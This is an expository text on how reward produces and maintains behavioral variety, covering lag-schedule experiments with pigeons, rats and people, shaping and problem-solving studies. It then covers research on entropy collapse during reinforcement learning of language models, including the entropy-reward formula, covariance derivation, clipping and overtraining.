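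### Variety as a by-product of extinction

Some researchers accept all of these results but doubt that the animals learned to vary. Nergaard and Holth apply Holth's explanation of Hou's new movements to lag schedules. When an animal repeats a response that has just earned food, the lag rule withholds the next reward, so that response weakens and others take its place. Nergaard and Holth call this "direct extinction of repetition." Machado had earlier argued that strengthening the weakest responses and weakening the strongest is enough to maintain variety. Barba developed the idea into his balance hypothesis, in which the schedule keeps evening out the strengths of the responses so that none can take over.

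Nergaard and Holth argue that if reward could strengthen variability directly, variability should respond to changes in procedure as other rewarded behavior does. They list several ways in which it doesn't.

Pigeons rewarded for varying their pecks did better when they were made to pause between them. In Morris's 1987 experiment, pigeons earned food for four-peck sequences that differed from the previous two. When they could peck freely, fewer than 32% of their sequences met the rule. When the keys went dark for two seconds after each peck, about 75% did. Random pecking would have met it 88% of the time. Morris (1989), in *The Effects of Lag Value on the Operant Control of Response Variability*, found the same large difference with six pigeons whose sequences had to differ from the previous 2, 4 or 6. Neuringer found that pauses also helped rats vary their sequences, with most of the gain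 coming from the first second of delay. Rats that had to repeat the sequence LLRR did worse when the pauses exceeded six seconds.

Freely pecking birds failed more than two-thirds of the time on a rule that should have been easy, which is a serious problem for the idea that reward alone produces variety. Pigeons tend to peck rapidly at a single key, and a pause breaks this up. But the pauses can't explain why the birds varied much less in the yoked phases than in the lag phases, because Page and Neuringer used half-second pauses in both.

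Animals normally find long sequences harder to learn than short ones, but under a lag rule they earn more food when the sequences are longer. Page and Neuringer showed this at Lag 3 with sequences of four, six and eight pecks. Variation within the sequences hardly changed. A random responder would improve too, meeting the rule 82%, 95% and 99% of the time (see the table above), because it would have more sequences to draw from. The result counts against the idea that pigeons remember earlier sequences and avoid them, but it doesn't favor extinction over reward as the explanation for random pecking.

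Odum and colleagues found that delaying food disrupted pigeons that had to repeat a sequence but had little effect on those that had to vary. Wagner and Neuringer found that delays slightly increased variability when the required variability was low or medium and slightly reduced it when the required variability was high.

Neuringer and Jensen have an explanation that fits their own view. Animals repeat themselves most just before food arrives, as Cherot's rats did. A delay stops them from responding in that period, which removes some of the repetition and could offset the usual damage from delay.

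Rats that had to repeat the sequence LLRR made many more errors after an injection of alcohol, while rats on a lag schedule, which earned food by varying, stayed as variable as before. Neuringer takes this as a sign that varying doesn't depend on memory. Alcohol could also produce this result simply by making behavior less orderly, since disorder wouldn't stop the rats on the lag schedule from earning food.

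Nergaard and Holth's most important objection is that the yoked control rules out a general effect of missing food, but not the effect of missing food for repetition. A yoked pigeon misses as much food as a pigeon on the lag schedule. But the lag schedule withholds food whenever the bird repeats a recent sequence, while in the yoked phase the bird can peck its favorite sequence on every trial and still get all the food on the record, so nothing specifically weakens that sequence.

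The objection is correct, and no yoked control could address it. Any rule that rewards only different responses leaves repeated ones unrewarded. Ordinary training also leaves some responses unrewarded. A rat that earns food only for hard presses gets none for soft ones, yet psychologists still say that reward made it press harder. Nergaard and Holth acknowledge that extinction is part of every procedure that rewards some responses and not others. They reply that most other kinds of trained behavior stop depending on extinction once the animal has learned the task, whereas in a lag schedule the set of unrewarded responses keeps changing.

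The two sides therefore disagree about whether a trained animal has learned to behave unpredictably or has a collection of specific responses whose strengths rise and fall from trial to trial.

Two of Neuringer's experiments provide some direct evidence for rising and falling strengths. In one, a rat that had just earned food tended to begin the next sequence on the lever where it had ended the last one. After a failure, it was more likely to switch. In the other, his choice experiment, a pigeon was more likely to repeat a whole sequence immediately if it had just earned food. So reward still encouraged repetition in the short term, even in birds that were being rewarded for varying.

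Nergaard and Holth think researchers would see more of this if they looked at smaller units. Experimenters count sequences of four or eight pecks, but a pigeon may learn single pecks, or pairs such as "left, then right." Page and Neuringer had dismissed extinction as the main cause because their pigeons couldn't learn to repeat a particular eight-peck sequence, and extinction can hardly act on repetition that a bird can't produce. That argument fails if extinction acts on pairs of pecks, which a pigeon can easily repeat.

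### Experiments that might decide between the accounts

In Denney and Neuringer's experiment, the difference between the rats' behavior with the two cues was largest immediately after the cue changed, before the rats had gone unrewarded for repeating anything under the new cue. This is difficult to explain by moment-to-moment extinction. It resembles Hou's behavior in session 16, when she opened with breaches and somersaults instead of the tail slap that had last earned fish. The rats must have learned something in earlier sessions that the cue could trigger at once, but it need not have been a general tendency to vary. They might have learned to switch levers more often when that cue was on.

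Hopson, Burt and Neuringer (2002) alternated five rats between periods in which food depended on varying and periods in which only LLLL earned food, with no cue to mark the change. They kept the chance of food about equal by rewarding LLLL only some of the time. The rats varied more and more after a change to the varying rule, and less and less after a change to the repeating rule, until LLLL dominated. Neuringer argues that if withholding food simply caused variability, the rats should have become more variable after both changes, since each made their current behavior less successful.

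This rules out the simplest version of the extinction account, but Nergaard and Holth's version predicts much the same outcome. When the rule changes to repeating, LLLL earns food and gains strength, while every other sequence goes unrewarded and weakens. When the rule changes back to varying, LLLL earns no food because the rat has been using it too often, and rarer sequences are rewarded instead. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the rat has learned when to vary or whether its individual responses are gaining and losing strength.

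Some pigeons earn food on every trial of a session, which looks like a more direct problem for Nergaard and Holth. They mention a bird that did this in one of Page and Neuringer's Lag 5 sessions, with eight-peck sequences. Because the bird never failed, no extinction occurred during the session to keep its behavior variable. They suggest that such birds may cycle through a few sequences, and that extinction may have had its effect earlier in training. But the table shows that a random responder fails Lag 5 only about once in 50 trials with sequences of this length, so extinction can be very rare even when a bird is not cycling. The balance hypothesis would then require either that a few failures have a lasting effect or that extinction acts only when a bird starts to repeat itself.

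In a 2018 experiment by Galizio and colleagues, pigeons worked on lag schedules in two alternating conditions before the researchers stopped all food in one of them. Variability fell in that condition only, according to the abstract on Behaviorist Book Club, a website about behavior analysis. If extinction had kept the birds variable, their variability should have risen, at least at first. The result fits better with variability as a learned behavior that fades when it is no longer rewarded. It isn't conclusive, because a lag schedule keeps giving food for rare responses while withholding it for common ones, and total extinction removes both parts of that process. Other extinction experiments, including one with three groups of rats, have found a slight rise in variability.

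In a 1997 experiment, which Behaviorist Book Club also summarizes, Machado tried to produce variety without rewarding it directly. Pigeons earned food for any eight-peck sequence that included a certain number of switches between the keys. A bird that had to switch once could have earned food on every trial by pecking LRRRRRRR, yet the birds produced many different sequences. Machado suggested that lag schedules may also work indirectly, by changing how often a bird switches. But pigeons on a Lag 25 schedule in the same study eventually varied more than the birds rewarded for switching.

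*Mechanisms Underlying Reinforced Behavioral Variability* reports three further pigeon experiments that tested Machado's explanation. In two of them, the researchers matched the proportion of sequences that earned food across the conditions they compared. According to the paper, the results limit how widely the explanation applies and suggest that pigeons can learn, under at least some rules, that food is more likely to follow nonrepetitive behavior. Doughty and Galizio hold a similar view, but they think the relevant unit may be only two pecks long. A pigeon could learn that long runs of pecking the same key, or of constantly switching keys, tend not to earn food, and that a mixture of the two tends to earn it. It would then produce varied sequences without comparing one sequence with another.

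The clearest evidence that people can learn to behave randomly comes from Neuringer's 1986 experiment with high school and college students, who typed long series of 1s and 2s. He asked them to imitate a series of coin tosses, but their first 6,000 responses failed standard statistical tests of randomness. He then gave them feedback on the tests after every 100 responses, adding tests until there were ten. By the end, their series matched a random process on all ten. Nergaard and Holth's objection, which doesn't apply to the pigeons and rats, is that the students also received explanations of the tests and advice on how to change their responses, so the feedback may have worked more as instruction than as reward.

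In *Effect of signaled reinforcement on response variability* (2023), Reed tested whether a signal accompanying food affects variability. Reed trained 16 rats to make four-press sequences on a Lag 8 schedule. Half heard a half-second tone each time they earned a pellet, and the other half did not. After 40 sessions, the groups switched. In both phases, the group with the tone had the higher average U-value. All eight rats that began without the tone became more variable when Reed added it. Removing it had a weaker effect. Of the eight rats that lost the tone, four became less variable, three hardly changed and one became more variable.

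Reed found that the tone also increased variability in a second experiment, where the schedule rewarded rarely used sequences. In a third, the rats could earn food without varying, and the tone made them less variable. If reward only strengthened the last sequence, the clearer signal from the tone should have increased repetition in all three experiments. Reed concludes that the tone helps rats learn whatever the schedule rewards, and that variability therefore behaves like other operants.

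The extinction account could explain the tone's effects. When a tone accompanies every pellet, a missing pellet is also easier to notice, so a repeated sequence might weaken faster on a lag schedule. When the rats could earn food by repeating themselves, the tone would instead strengthen their favorite sequence. Reed accepts that the signal could help animals learn about the individual response, the overall rule or both.

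Nergaard and Holth want experiments without forced pauses, in which the animals choose among clearly distinct movements instead of sequences on two similar levers. An observer could then see whether an animal repeats each newly rewarded movement until the rewards for it stop, as Holth's rat did with the chain, or immediately switches to a different one.

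## How rats and pigeons reach behavior they have not shown before

Lag schedules make animals produce a wider variety of sequences, whether or not the animals have learned to vary. This helps in training because a trainer can reward only what the animal does.

"New behavior" can mean a rare action that becomes frequent, familiar actions combined in an order the animal has never used, or a movement whose form nobody has seen before. Most laboratory experiments study rare responses because a computer can count them.

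### Where the variants come from

Suppose a rat presses a lever with an average force of 10 grams, and the forces follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 grams. Only about one press in 3.5 million would reach 20 grams, so a trainer who waited for one would probably never reward anything. If the trainer instead rewards the hardest presses the rat makes now, the average force rises. Once the average is 14 grams, about one press in 740 reaches 20 grams, and at 16 grams, about one in 44 does.

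This assumes that the presses stay as varied as they were. If reward also reduced their standard deviation to 1 gram, a rat averaging 16 grams would produce a 20-gram press only about once in 31,600 presses. Shaping can stall this way even when every earlier step has worked.

Lee (2004), in *Order effects of variability-contingent and variability-independent point delivery*, notes that behavior always varies somewhat, even when food is not withheld and variety is not rewarded, because no animal can repeat a movement exactly.

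Stahlman and colleagues discuss the idea that animals vary more when they expect less reward. A rat that changes a successful way of pressing may lose its food, and it has less to lose if it expects little. Two experiments with pigeons fit this idea. Larger rewards made the birds' pecking less variable in place and timing, while a four-second delay before the food made it more variable.

As shaping succeeds, the animal comes to expect food, so its behavior may become less varied just when the next step requires variety. Withholding food makes behavior more varied, but the animal may give up. Neuringer, in *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* (2004), recommends using food both to strengthen particular responses and to keep the animal's behavior varied.

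A learner that varies too little can also get stuck with a poor option. In 1985 Mullins and Rincover let children choose among five cards. One card gave food every time, and the other four gave it on every second, fourth, seventh or eleventh choice. Children without autism tried all five and quickly learned to choose the best one. Children with autism tried only some of the cards and often came to prefer one that gave food less often.

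### Rewarding variety and a target together

In 1993 Neuringer tested whether food could maintain variety and select a single sequence at the same time. Each trial consisted of four left or right responses, which allows 16 sequences. The animals first learned to vary under a Lag 5 rule. Neuringer then chose two sequences, such as LRRR and RLLL. One always earned food and the other never did, while the remaining 14 still earned food only when they met the lag rule. The always-rewarded sequence became more common than any other, and the never-rewarded one became rarer. When Neuringer swapped the rules for the two sequences, their frequencies changed to match.

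Some targets were much harder to establish than others. LLLL quickly became common, but the animals didn't learn LLLR. One likely reason is that rats and pigeons tend to stay on the same side. The table compares an animal that chooses at random with an imaginary one that repeats its last response 90% of the time.

| Target | Switches between sides | Share of trials if choosing at random | Share of trials if repeating 90% of the time |
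|---|---|---|---|
| LLLL | 0 | 6.3% | 36% |
| LLLR | 1 | 6.3% | 4.1% |
| RRLR | 2 | 6.3% | 0.45% |
| RLLRL | 3 | 3.1% | 0.045% |

The food for variety was also part of the problem, because it left animals with less to gain from repeating the target sequence. Under Lag 5, with the target always rewarded, an animal that responds at random earns food on about 74% of trials. Repeating the target every time would raise that to 100%, but the gain may not be worth the effort if the target is awkward to produce.

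Neuringer therefore gradually reduced how often variety earned food, while the target still earned food every time. The animals then learned even RRLR, the hardest target. A control group that could earn food only for RRLR never learned it. Frequent food for variety had probably helped the animals find the target, and making that food less frequent made the target worth repeating. If an animal completes ten trials a minute, for example, and food for variety comes once a minute, varying earns food on about one trial in ten.

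But the extra food might have helped simply by keeping the animals at work. To find out, Neuringer, Deiss and Olson (2000) trained 30 rats in three groups. Each trial consisted of five lever presses, and every rat got a food pellet whenever it produced the target RLLRL. (Some summaries give the target as LLRLR.) The groups differed in what else earned food:

- **Variety:** about once a minute, a rat could earn a pellet for a sequence that made up less than 3% of its responses. An even spread over the 32 possible sequences would give each about 3.1%.
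- **Any sequence:** a rat could earn extra pellets on the same one-minute schedule, whatever sequence it pressed.
- **Target only:** a rat got no other food.

Only the rats rewarded for variety learned the target. The target-only rats rarely produced it, so they rarely got food and eventually almost stopped pressing. The imaginary animal in the table would produce RLLRL only about once in 2,200 trials.

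The rats rewarded for any sequence failed for a different reason. They pressed about as fast as the rats rewarded for variety, so they didn't lack motivation. But they could earn their extra food by repeating whatever they already did, and they produced the target too seldom for its reward to have much effect. Extra food alone was therefore not enough. The comparison doesn't show whether the rats rewarded for variety had learned to vary, because extinction of repetition would also have led them to the target more often.

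The rats' success rate stayed below 25% of trials in the learning curves that Doolan and Bizo (2013) reproduce in *Reinforced Behavioral Variability in Humans*. They also note that sequence length varied across the rats' five phases, and that the groups differed more clearly when the sequences were longer. This makes sense because each additional press halves the chance of hitting a target at random.

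Grunow and Neuringer (2002) required four groups of rats to meet different minimum levels of variety, and always rewarded a target sequence with food. All four groups learned an easy target, but the more variable groups learned it faster. Their advantage was larger with a difficult target, which rats learned faster the more variety they were required to show.

In all of these experiments, the animals came to make a rare response often. They could already press or peck on either side, and a difficult target was only an unlikely order of those responses. An animal might never have produced that order before, but it was among the sequences the computer was programmed to allow from the start.

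### Hidden food in an unfamiliar room

Arnesen (2000), in an unpublished bachelor's thesis at Reed College, used a less restricted task. Rats earned food for doing different things with an object. A rat given a soup can, for instance, got food the first time it went inside, and then had to do something else, such as rolling the can or climbing on it. The rats trained with 12 objects, one per session. A second group had the same objects in an identical chamber but received food regardless of what they did with them. A third group received only handling.

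Each rat then spent 20 minutes in a room of about 6 by 8 feet with 30 unfamiliar objects on the floor, including a toy truck, some metal pipes and a doll's chest of drawers. Each object had a small piece of food hidden inside. The rats rewarded for variety found significantly more food than the other two groups, which found about the same amount as each other. They also explored more and seemed bolder, while many of the other rats showed signs of fear.

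The successful rats may have done better for reasons other than variety. They had also learned that handling strange objects leads to food, and they may have lost their fear of such objects. A group rewarded for doing the same thing with every object would have helped separate these explanations. The experiment still showed that the benefits of training carried over to objects the rats had never seen. Their new behavior consisted of ordinary actions applied to unfamiliar objects.

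### Students who learned better without extra rewards

The first attempts to repeat the rat experiment with human adults had the opposite result. Maes and van der Goot (2006), in *Human operant learning under concurrent reinforcement of response variability*, asked 60 students to type six-digit sequences of 1s and 2s. The target was 211212, one of the sequences typed least often in a pilot study. The word "correct" appeared on the screen for half a second after a rewarded sequence. One group also got this feedback for varied sequences, another also got it for other sequences whether or not they varied, and the control group got it only for the target. The control group was the most likely to learn the target.

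Doolan and Bizo followed the rat procedure more closely. They divided 39 students evenly among the three conditions and used the same target, with points as the reward. Extra points were available about once a minute. The session lasted 360 sequences or 50 minutes. By the final sixth of the session, eight of the 13 students in the control group were typing the target on at least 90% of trials, compared with two in each of the other groups. The control group produced significantly more targets in that period than the group rewarded for variety. The group rewarded for any sequence did not differ significantly from either.

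The target-only students had neither of the problems that kept the rats in the control groups from succeeding. They kept responding, and they had little trouble finding the target because there were only 64 possible sequences. A student typing at random would hit it between five and six times on average in 360 attempts, and would have a 99.7% chance of hitting it at least once. Each sequence stayed on the screen for two seconds after the last digit, so a student who remembered it could learn the target from one success, while the rats needed many sessions.

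The extra points may have misled the students, because Doolan and Bizo told them to figure out the correct sequence. In the control group, only the correct sequence earned points, but in the other groups a student might earn a point for 112221, try it again and get nothing. Doolan and Bizo suggest that the extra points may have distracted students from a task that was too easy for variety to help. They also warn that a sequence people rarely produce isn't necessarily difficult to learn.

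Other studies with people had different results. Lee describes an unpublished 2002 experiment in which Seymour gave preschool children a version of the rat task. All the children rewarded for variety learned the target, and none of those rewarded regardless of sequence did. Of the four children rewarded only for the target, two kept varying and eventually learned it. The other two became more repetitive and didn't. The groups were small, but the results suggest that learning the target depended on varying, whether or not variety was rewarded.

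Of the six undergraduates Lee tested, some learned the target sequence while they could still earn points for other sequences, and this happened with both high and low variability. Others learned it after those points had stopped, and one never did.

Neuringer suggested that the results for people and animals might become more alike if experimenters left out the instructions to find a correct sequence and offered a larger prize. Hansson and Neuringer (2018), in *Reinforcement of variability facilitates learning in humans*, later used a computer game in which students who earned rewards for varying were more likely than control students to learn a difficult sequence. Behaviorist Book Club summarizes another experiment, with 20 university students, in which rewarding other sequences under a Lag 10 rule helped them learn difficult five-response targets.

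Rewarding variety therefore seems most useful when people would otherwise repeat a few responses or give up before finding the target. It can hinder learning when they are already searching and need to know which response was right.

### A pigeon that joined four skills

Reward can also prepare an animal to solve a problem when the solution itself has never been rewarded. In 1984 Epstein and three colleagues gave pigeons a test that psychologists had long used with chimpanzees. A small model banana hung out of reach, and a box stood elsewhere in the chamber. Three birds had learned to push a box toward a green spot on the floor and, separately, to climb onto a box and peck the banana. They had also learned not to jump or fly at the banana. None had ever pushed a box to the banana, but all three solved the problem in about one to two minutes. Each bird first looked back and forth between the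 banana and the box, then pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked the banana.

Birds with incomplete training usually failed. In the test, birds didn't climb or push unless they had learned to. Birds that had learned to push, but not toward a target, pushed the box around aimlessly, though one of them solved the problem after 14 minutes. Another bird had all the necessary skills but had never learned not to jump and fly at the banana. It spent several minutes jumping and flying at it, and took about seven minutes in total to solve the problem.

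In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, Epstein (1987) added a closed door between the bird and the box. The experiment's single pigeon had separately learned to open the door, push the box toward a target, climb onto a box and peck the banana. The training took about 28 hours, including 12 hours of earlier practice at pushing.

In the test, the pigeon first stretched toward the banana. After about 10 seconds it went to the door and pecked it open. For nearly a minute, it alternated between stretching toward the banana and pecking the open door. At 107 seconds it began to push the box out. It stopped halfway across the chamber, climbed onto it and couldn't reach the banana. After a second failed attempt, it pushed the box the rest of the way, overshot, pushed it back and overshot again. It then climbed onto the box and pecked the banana, 237 seconds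 after the start.

Epstein explains this with resurgence and a process he calls automatic chaining. When stretching toward the banana didn't work, other actions that had earned food in the chamber returned, which is resurgence. Chaining occurred because some of these actions changed the scene in a way that prompted the next one. Opening the door exposed the box, which the bird had learned to push. Pushing the box toward the banana gradually recreated the conditions in which the bird had learned to climb and peck. The bird got no food during the test until it had solved the problem, so reward couldn't have built up the full sequence one step at a time.

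This is good evidence that an animal can put old actions together in a new order. But it is one test of one bird, as Epstein acknowledges, and the bird had taken part in an earlier problem-solving experiment. The trainers had also chosen skills that fitted the problem. Even so, the bird could have failed by trapping the box behind the open door or by stopping too soon.

The training in pushing comes closer to producing a new form of movement. The trainers first rewarded aimless pushes at the box, then pecks at the green spot. Next they mounted the box on a thin wire that limited its movement, with the spot at one end, and rewarded the bird for looking at the spot and pushing the box toward it. They then removed the wire, placed the box close to the spot and gradually increased the distance. The wire made accurate pushes likely before the bird could make them unaided, so the trainers didn't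 have to wait for one to happen by chance.

But pigeons already walk, peck and look at things, so aimed pushing could itself be a combination of old actions. To show that reward had produced a new form of behavior, an experimenter would need a long record of the animal's movements before training. Epstein doesn't report one for the pigeon. Malia's drawings in the silt are otherwise a stronger candidate for a new form, but nobody had such a record for Malia.

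## The training runs in which language models stopped varying

Shaping works only while an animal keeps varying its behavior, and reinforcement learning of a language model also depends on variety in the sampled answers. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Ganqu Cui and colleagues measured how quickly this variety disappears and proposed a mechanism for the loss.

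### How fast entropy fell

The team trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math) on mathematics and programming problems. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 512 problems, and the researchers dropped any problem whose answers were all right or all wrong. Besides GRPO, they used three related algorithms that calculate the advantage differently. They added nothing to keep entropy up and did not penalize the model for drifting away from the base model.

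In every run, policy entropy dropped steeply at the start and kept falling toward zero, while scores on test problems rose quickly and then leveled off. Averaged over the 11 models, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement in scores. The first 800 steps, a third of training, accounted for 94% of the loss and 93% of the improvement.

Entropy can also fall in other kinds of task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent, which is a model that looks for information over several steps. The agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps.

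### A formula that predicts scores from entropy

Cui and colleagues found that one simple curve fitted the results:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is the model's score on test problems, H is its policy entropy in nats (natural-log units), and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. The quantity exp(H) is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, which is effectively how many options the model has at each step. The score is a linear function of this number. When H reaches 0, the model has one option left and the score is b − a, the highest the formula allows.

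If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, a hypothetical model would score 37% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 48% at 0.1 nats and 50% at zero. Once its entropy had fallen to 0.1 nats, further training could add only two percentage points.

For the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers fitted the formula's constants, a and b, to the first 36 training steps and then predicted the next 200. The predictions were off by an average of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three algorithms, including GRPO, produced the same curve when applied to the same model. The constants also changed smoothly with model size, so small models could help predict the results of larger ones.

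Cui and colleagues describe the model as trading entropy for reward, which suggests that the loss of entropy causes the higher score. The fit can't establish this, because entropy and scores both change quickly at first and slowly later. Plotting one against the other would give a smooth curve even if neither affected the other. The exponential shape adds little evidence, because between 0 and 0.5 nats the curve differs from a straight line by at most about 6% of its total height.

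Entropy can also fall without a loss of useful variety. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that the model may have eliminated errors or dropped redundant wording, rather than lost correct ways of solving a problem.

A better test of cause is to hold entropy up and measure the score. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B by adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level of 0.366 nats. Entropy ended at 0.309 nats, compared with 0.018 without the bonus. The model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 20.4% to 45.4% with the bonus and to 45.0% without it.

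The model could therefore improve without losing its entropy. But keeping the entropy raised the average score by less than half a point, so low entropy may not have been the main limit on the score. The benefit was larger on one competition, AIME 2024, where the model scored 34.0% when it kept its entropy and 31.4% when it didn't.

Cui and colleagues limit their formula to training without such interventions. They say it may not be universal, since other teams saw different patterns with other models or with answers from outside sources. When they raised entropy with methods called Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, they found no clear relation between the level of entropy and the score. They attribute the ceiling on scores to the way entropy falls, and reject the idea that it is built into reinforcement learning.

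### Why a rewarded answer can lose ground

Their explanation starts from how a model calculates its probabilities. It first computes a raw score, or logit, for each option. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all options)

Here z_i is the logit of option i. An option is normally a token, but the same arithmetic works for whole answers. The derivation, which Cui and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Jiacai Liu, assumes that training can adjust each logit separately.

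1. Suppose training changes each logit by a small amount Δz_i. The probability of option i then changes by about p_i × (Δz_i − m), where m is the average change in the logits, weighted by probability. An option becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than this average.
2. Entropy is H = −(sum of p_i log p_i). For small changes, it changes by about −(sum of log p_i × the change in p_i). A second term drops out because the changes in probability add up to zero.
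3. Putting the first step into the second gives ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz). Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when training mostly raises the logits of options that were already likely.
4. A policy gradient changes the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. This makes Δz_i = η × p_i × A_i, where η is the step size and A_i is the option's advantage. The factor p_i appears because the model samples a likely option more often, so that option receives more of the updates.

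Together these give

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log p, p × A)

In general, rewarding a likely option lowers entropy, and rewarding a rare one can raise it. Failure makes an option less likely, which raises entropy if the option was likely and lowers it if the option was already rare.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a problem, two of them correct. The average reward is 0.9, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.1 and the wrong one −0.9. The table shows one exact policy-gradient step of size 1.

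| Answer | Probability before | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 0.700 | +0.1 | +0.07 | 0.718 |
| Rarer, correct | 0.200 | +0.1 | +0.02 | 0.195 |
| Wrong | 0.100 | −0.9 | −0.09 | 0.087 |

The rarer correct answer becomes less likely even though it earned full reward, because its logit rises by only 0.02 while the probability-weighted average rise across all answers is 0.044. Entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.77 nats, and the covariance formula predicts the drop of 0.032 nats almost exactly.

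Most of this first drop is harmless. About 0.029 nats come from the model becoming more likely to answer correctly, and only 0.003 from the shift from the rarer correct answer to the common one. But the shift continues, and after a little over 50 steps the model gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, the common correct answer 89% and the rarer one 10%, half its original share. By then, more than a third of the lost entropy comes from reduced variety among correct answers.

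The natural policy gradient would avoid this. It adjusts for how strongly each logit affects the probabilities, and changes each logit by η × A_i, without the factor p_i. In the example, both correct logits rise by 0.1, and the probabilities become 0.747, 0.214 and 0.039. Entropy falls further than under the ordinary update, to 0.67 nats, but the correct answers keep their ratio of 7 to 2. Correct answers also keep their ratio in Mroueh's idealized version of GRPO. The reward is the same under both updates, so in this example the narrowing among correct answers comes from the extra weight that the ordinary update gives to likely answers. Developers rarely use the natural policy gradient on language models because it takes too much computation.

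The example is much simpler than a real model, in which the same parameters affect the probabilities of every token. Cui and colleagues checked their formula by training Qwen2.5-7B without clipping and treating each complete answer as one option. The covariance was large while entropy fell quickly, then shrank but stayed positive. They write in their abstract that the covariance and the change in entropy "matched exactly," but the curves in the experiment are only similar.

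Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison in five training runs and found that the covariance was generally only weakly correlated with the change in entropy. They suspect the cause is AdamW, the usual method for updating language models, because it rescales the change to each parameter, while the derivation assumes plain gradient steps. The covariance may therefore explain the general direction of entropy better than its movement from one step to the next.

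The covariance was higher on easy problems, where the model's likely answers are more often right, so easy problems probably contribute most to the fall in entropy. It was also concentrated in very few tokens. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

According to *STARE* (2026), raising the sampling temperature delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. A higher temperature evens out the token probabilities before sampling, so rare answers appear more often.

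### Positive advantages, clipping and reused answers

Researchers later looked for causes in the details of training. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including tokens with positive advantages, clipping, reusing answers from an older version of the model, and early overconfidence at a few important decision points. Jin and colleagues tested the first three.

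Reuse occurs because developers often split a batch of answers into parts and update the model after each part. From the second update on, the answers come from a slightly older version of the model, and researchers call such updates off-policy. The table shows how the number of updates and other changes to GRPO affected Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Jin and colleagues trained on about 17,000 math problems. The scores are averages over five tests.

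| Training run | Final entropy (nats) | Average score | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Two updates | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| Four updates | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Four, without negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Four, without positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| Four, with a higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
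| Four, without clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

With one update per batch, the model hasn't changed since it wrote the answers, so clipping has no effect. Entropy still fell by two-thirds, so reusing answers and clipping can't be the only causes of the collapse, though they can speed it up. Going from one update per batch to four raised the average score by less than a point and lowered pass@64 by about three points.

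Training without negative advantages produced the lowest entropy in the table, while training without positive advantages left the model with more entropy than it started with. Jin and colleagues explain that likely tokens make up most of any answer, so rewarding an answer mainly makes those tokens more likely, and penalizing a failed answer makes them less likely. *EntroPIC* (2025) also presents a proof that positive samples lower entropy and negative samples raise it.

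The proposed rule can't hold for every answer, however. In the three-answer example, about nine-tenths of the first drop in entropy comes from the penalty on the wrong answer, because that answer was already rare. The rule is more plausible for the tokens of a long text, because a wrong solution consists mostly of ordinary, likely tokens, and lowering their probabilities makes the alternatives more likely.

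Clipping can hold back a rare token that led to a correct answer without limiting a likely one. Under the usual setting, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since sampling. A token that starts at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but one that starts at 90% never reaches it, because a 20% rise would take it above 100%.

When Jin and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit to 28%, entropy ended above its starting level. When they instead allowed larger decreases in a token's probability, entropy fell to 0.016 nats. The standard limits made the collapse worse in this experiment, since removing clipping completely left the model with more entropy and almost the same average score.

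The evidence that the diversity of training problems affects entropy is less convincing. Jin and colleagues reduced the training set to 616 problems, chosen either for their similarity or at random. Entropy ended at 0.024 nats with the similar problems and 0.029 with the random ones, compared with 0.118 for the full set. In larger subsets, similar problems also usually gave slightly lower entropy, but at 5,031 problems they gave higher entropy. The size of the training set mattered much more than how similar its problems were.

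The model trained on the 616 similar problems lost most of its entropy but still scored 45.1% on average, about a point more than the model trained on the full set. However, its pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 69.6%, so it solved fewer problems when it had 64 attempts at each.

Training also made the model assign higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between those probabilities shrank. This overconfidence was worse in runs with lower entropy.

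Some of these results also held for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Going from one update per batch to four lowered its entropy from 0.136 to 0.038 nats. Its average score on the mathematics tests also fell, from 26.0% to 21.4%, so reusing answers worsened this model's performance even when it had only one attempt.

### Training on problems the model can already solve

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that most training goes to the wrong problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the whole set), and the model answered each problem eight times per epoch. The share of problems it got right at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. After the fifth epoch, its success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but its score on separate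 test problems stayed at about 72%.

The waste is greater if the aim is to solve as many problems as possible in many attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times the increase, which is close to zero once k × p is large. At p = 1/8, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is about 1.4 in a million billion. Chen and colleagues therefore regard further training on a problem as overtraining for pass@256 once the model has solved it once in eight attempts. Such training can add almost nothing to pass@256, but it can still concentrate probability on the most common solutions. In the three-answer example, the model started with a 90% chance of success, so the 50 or so steps that halved the rarer correct answer's share did not meaningfully improve pass@256.

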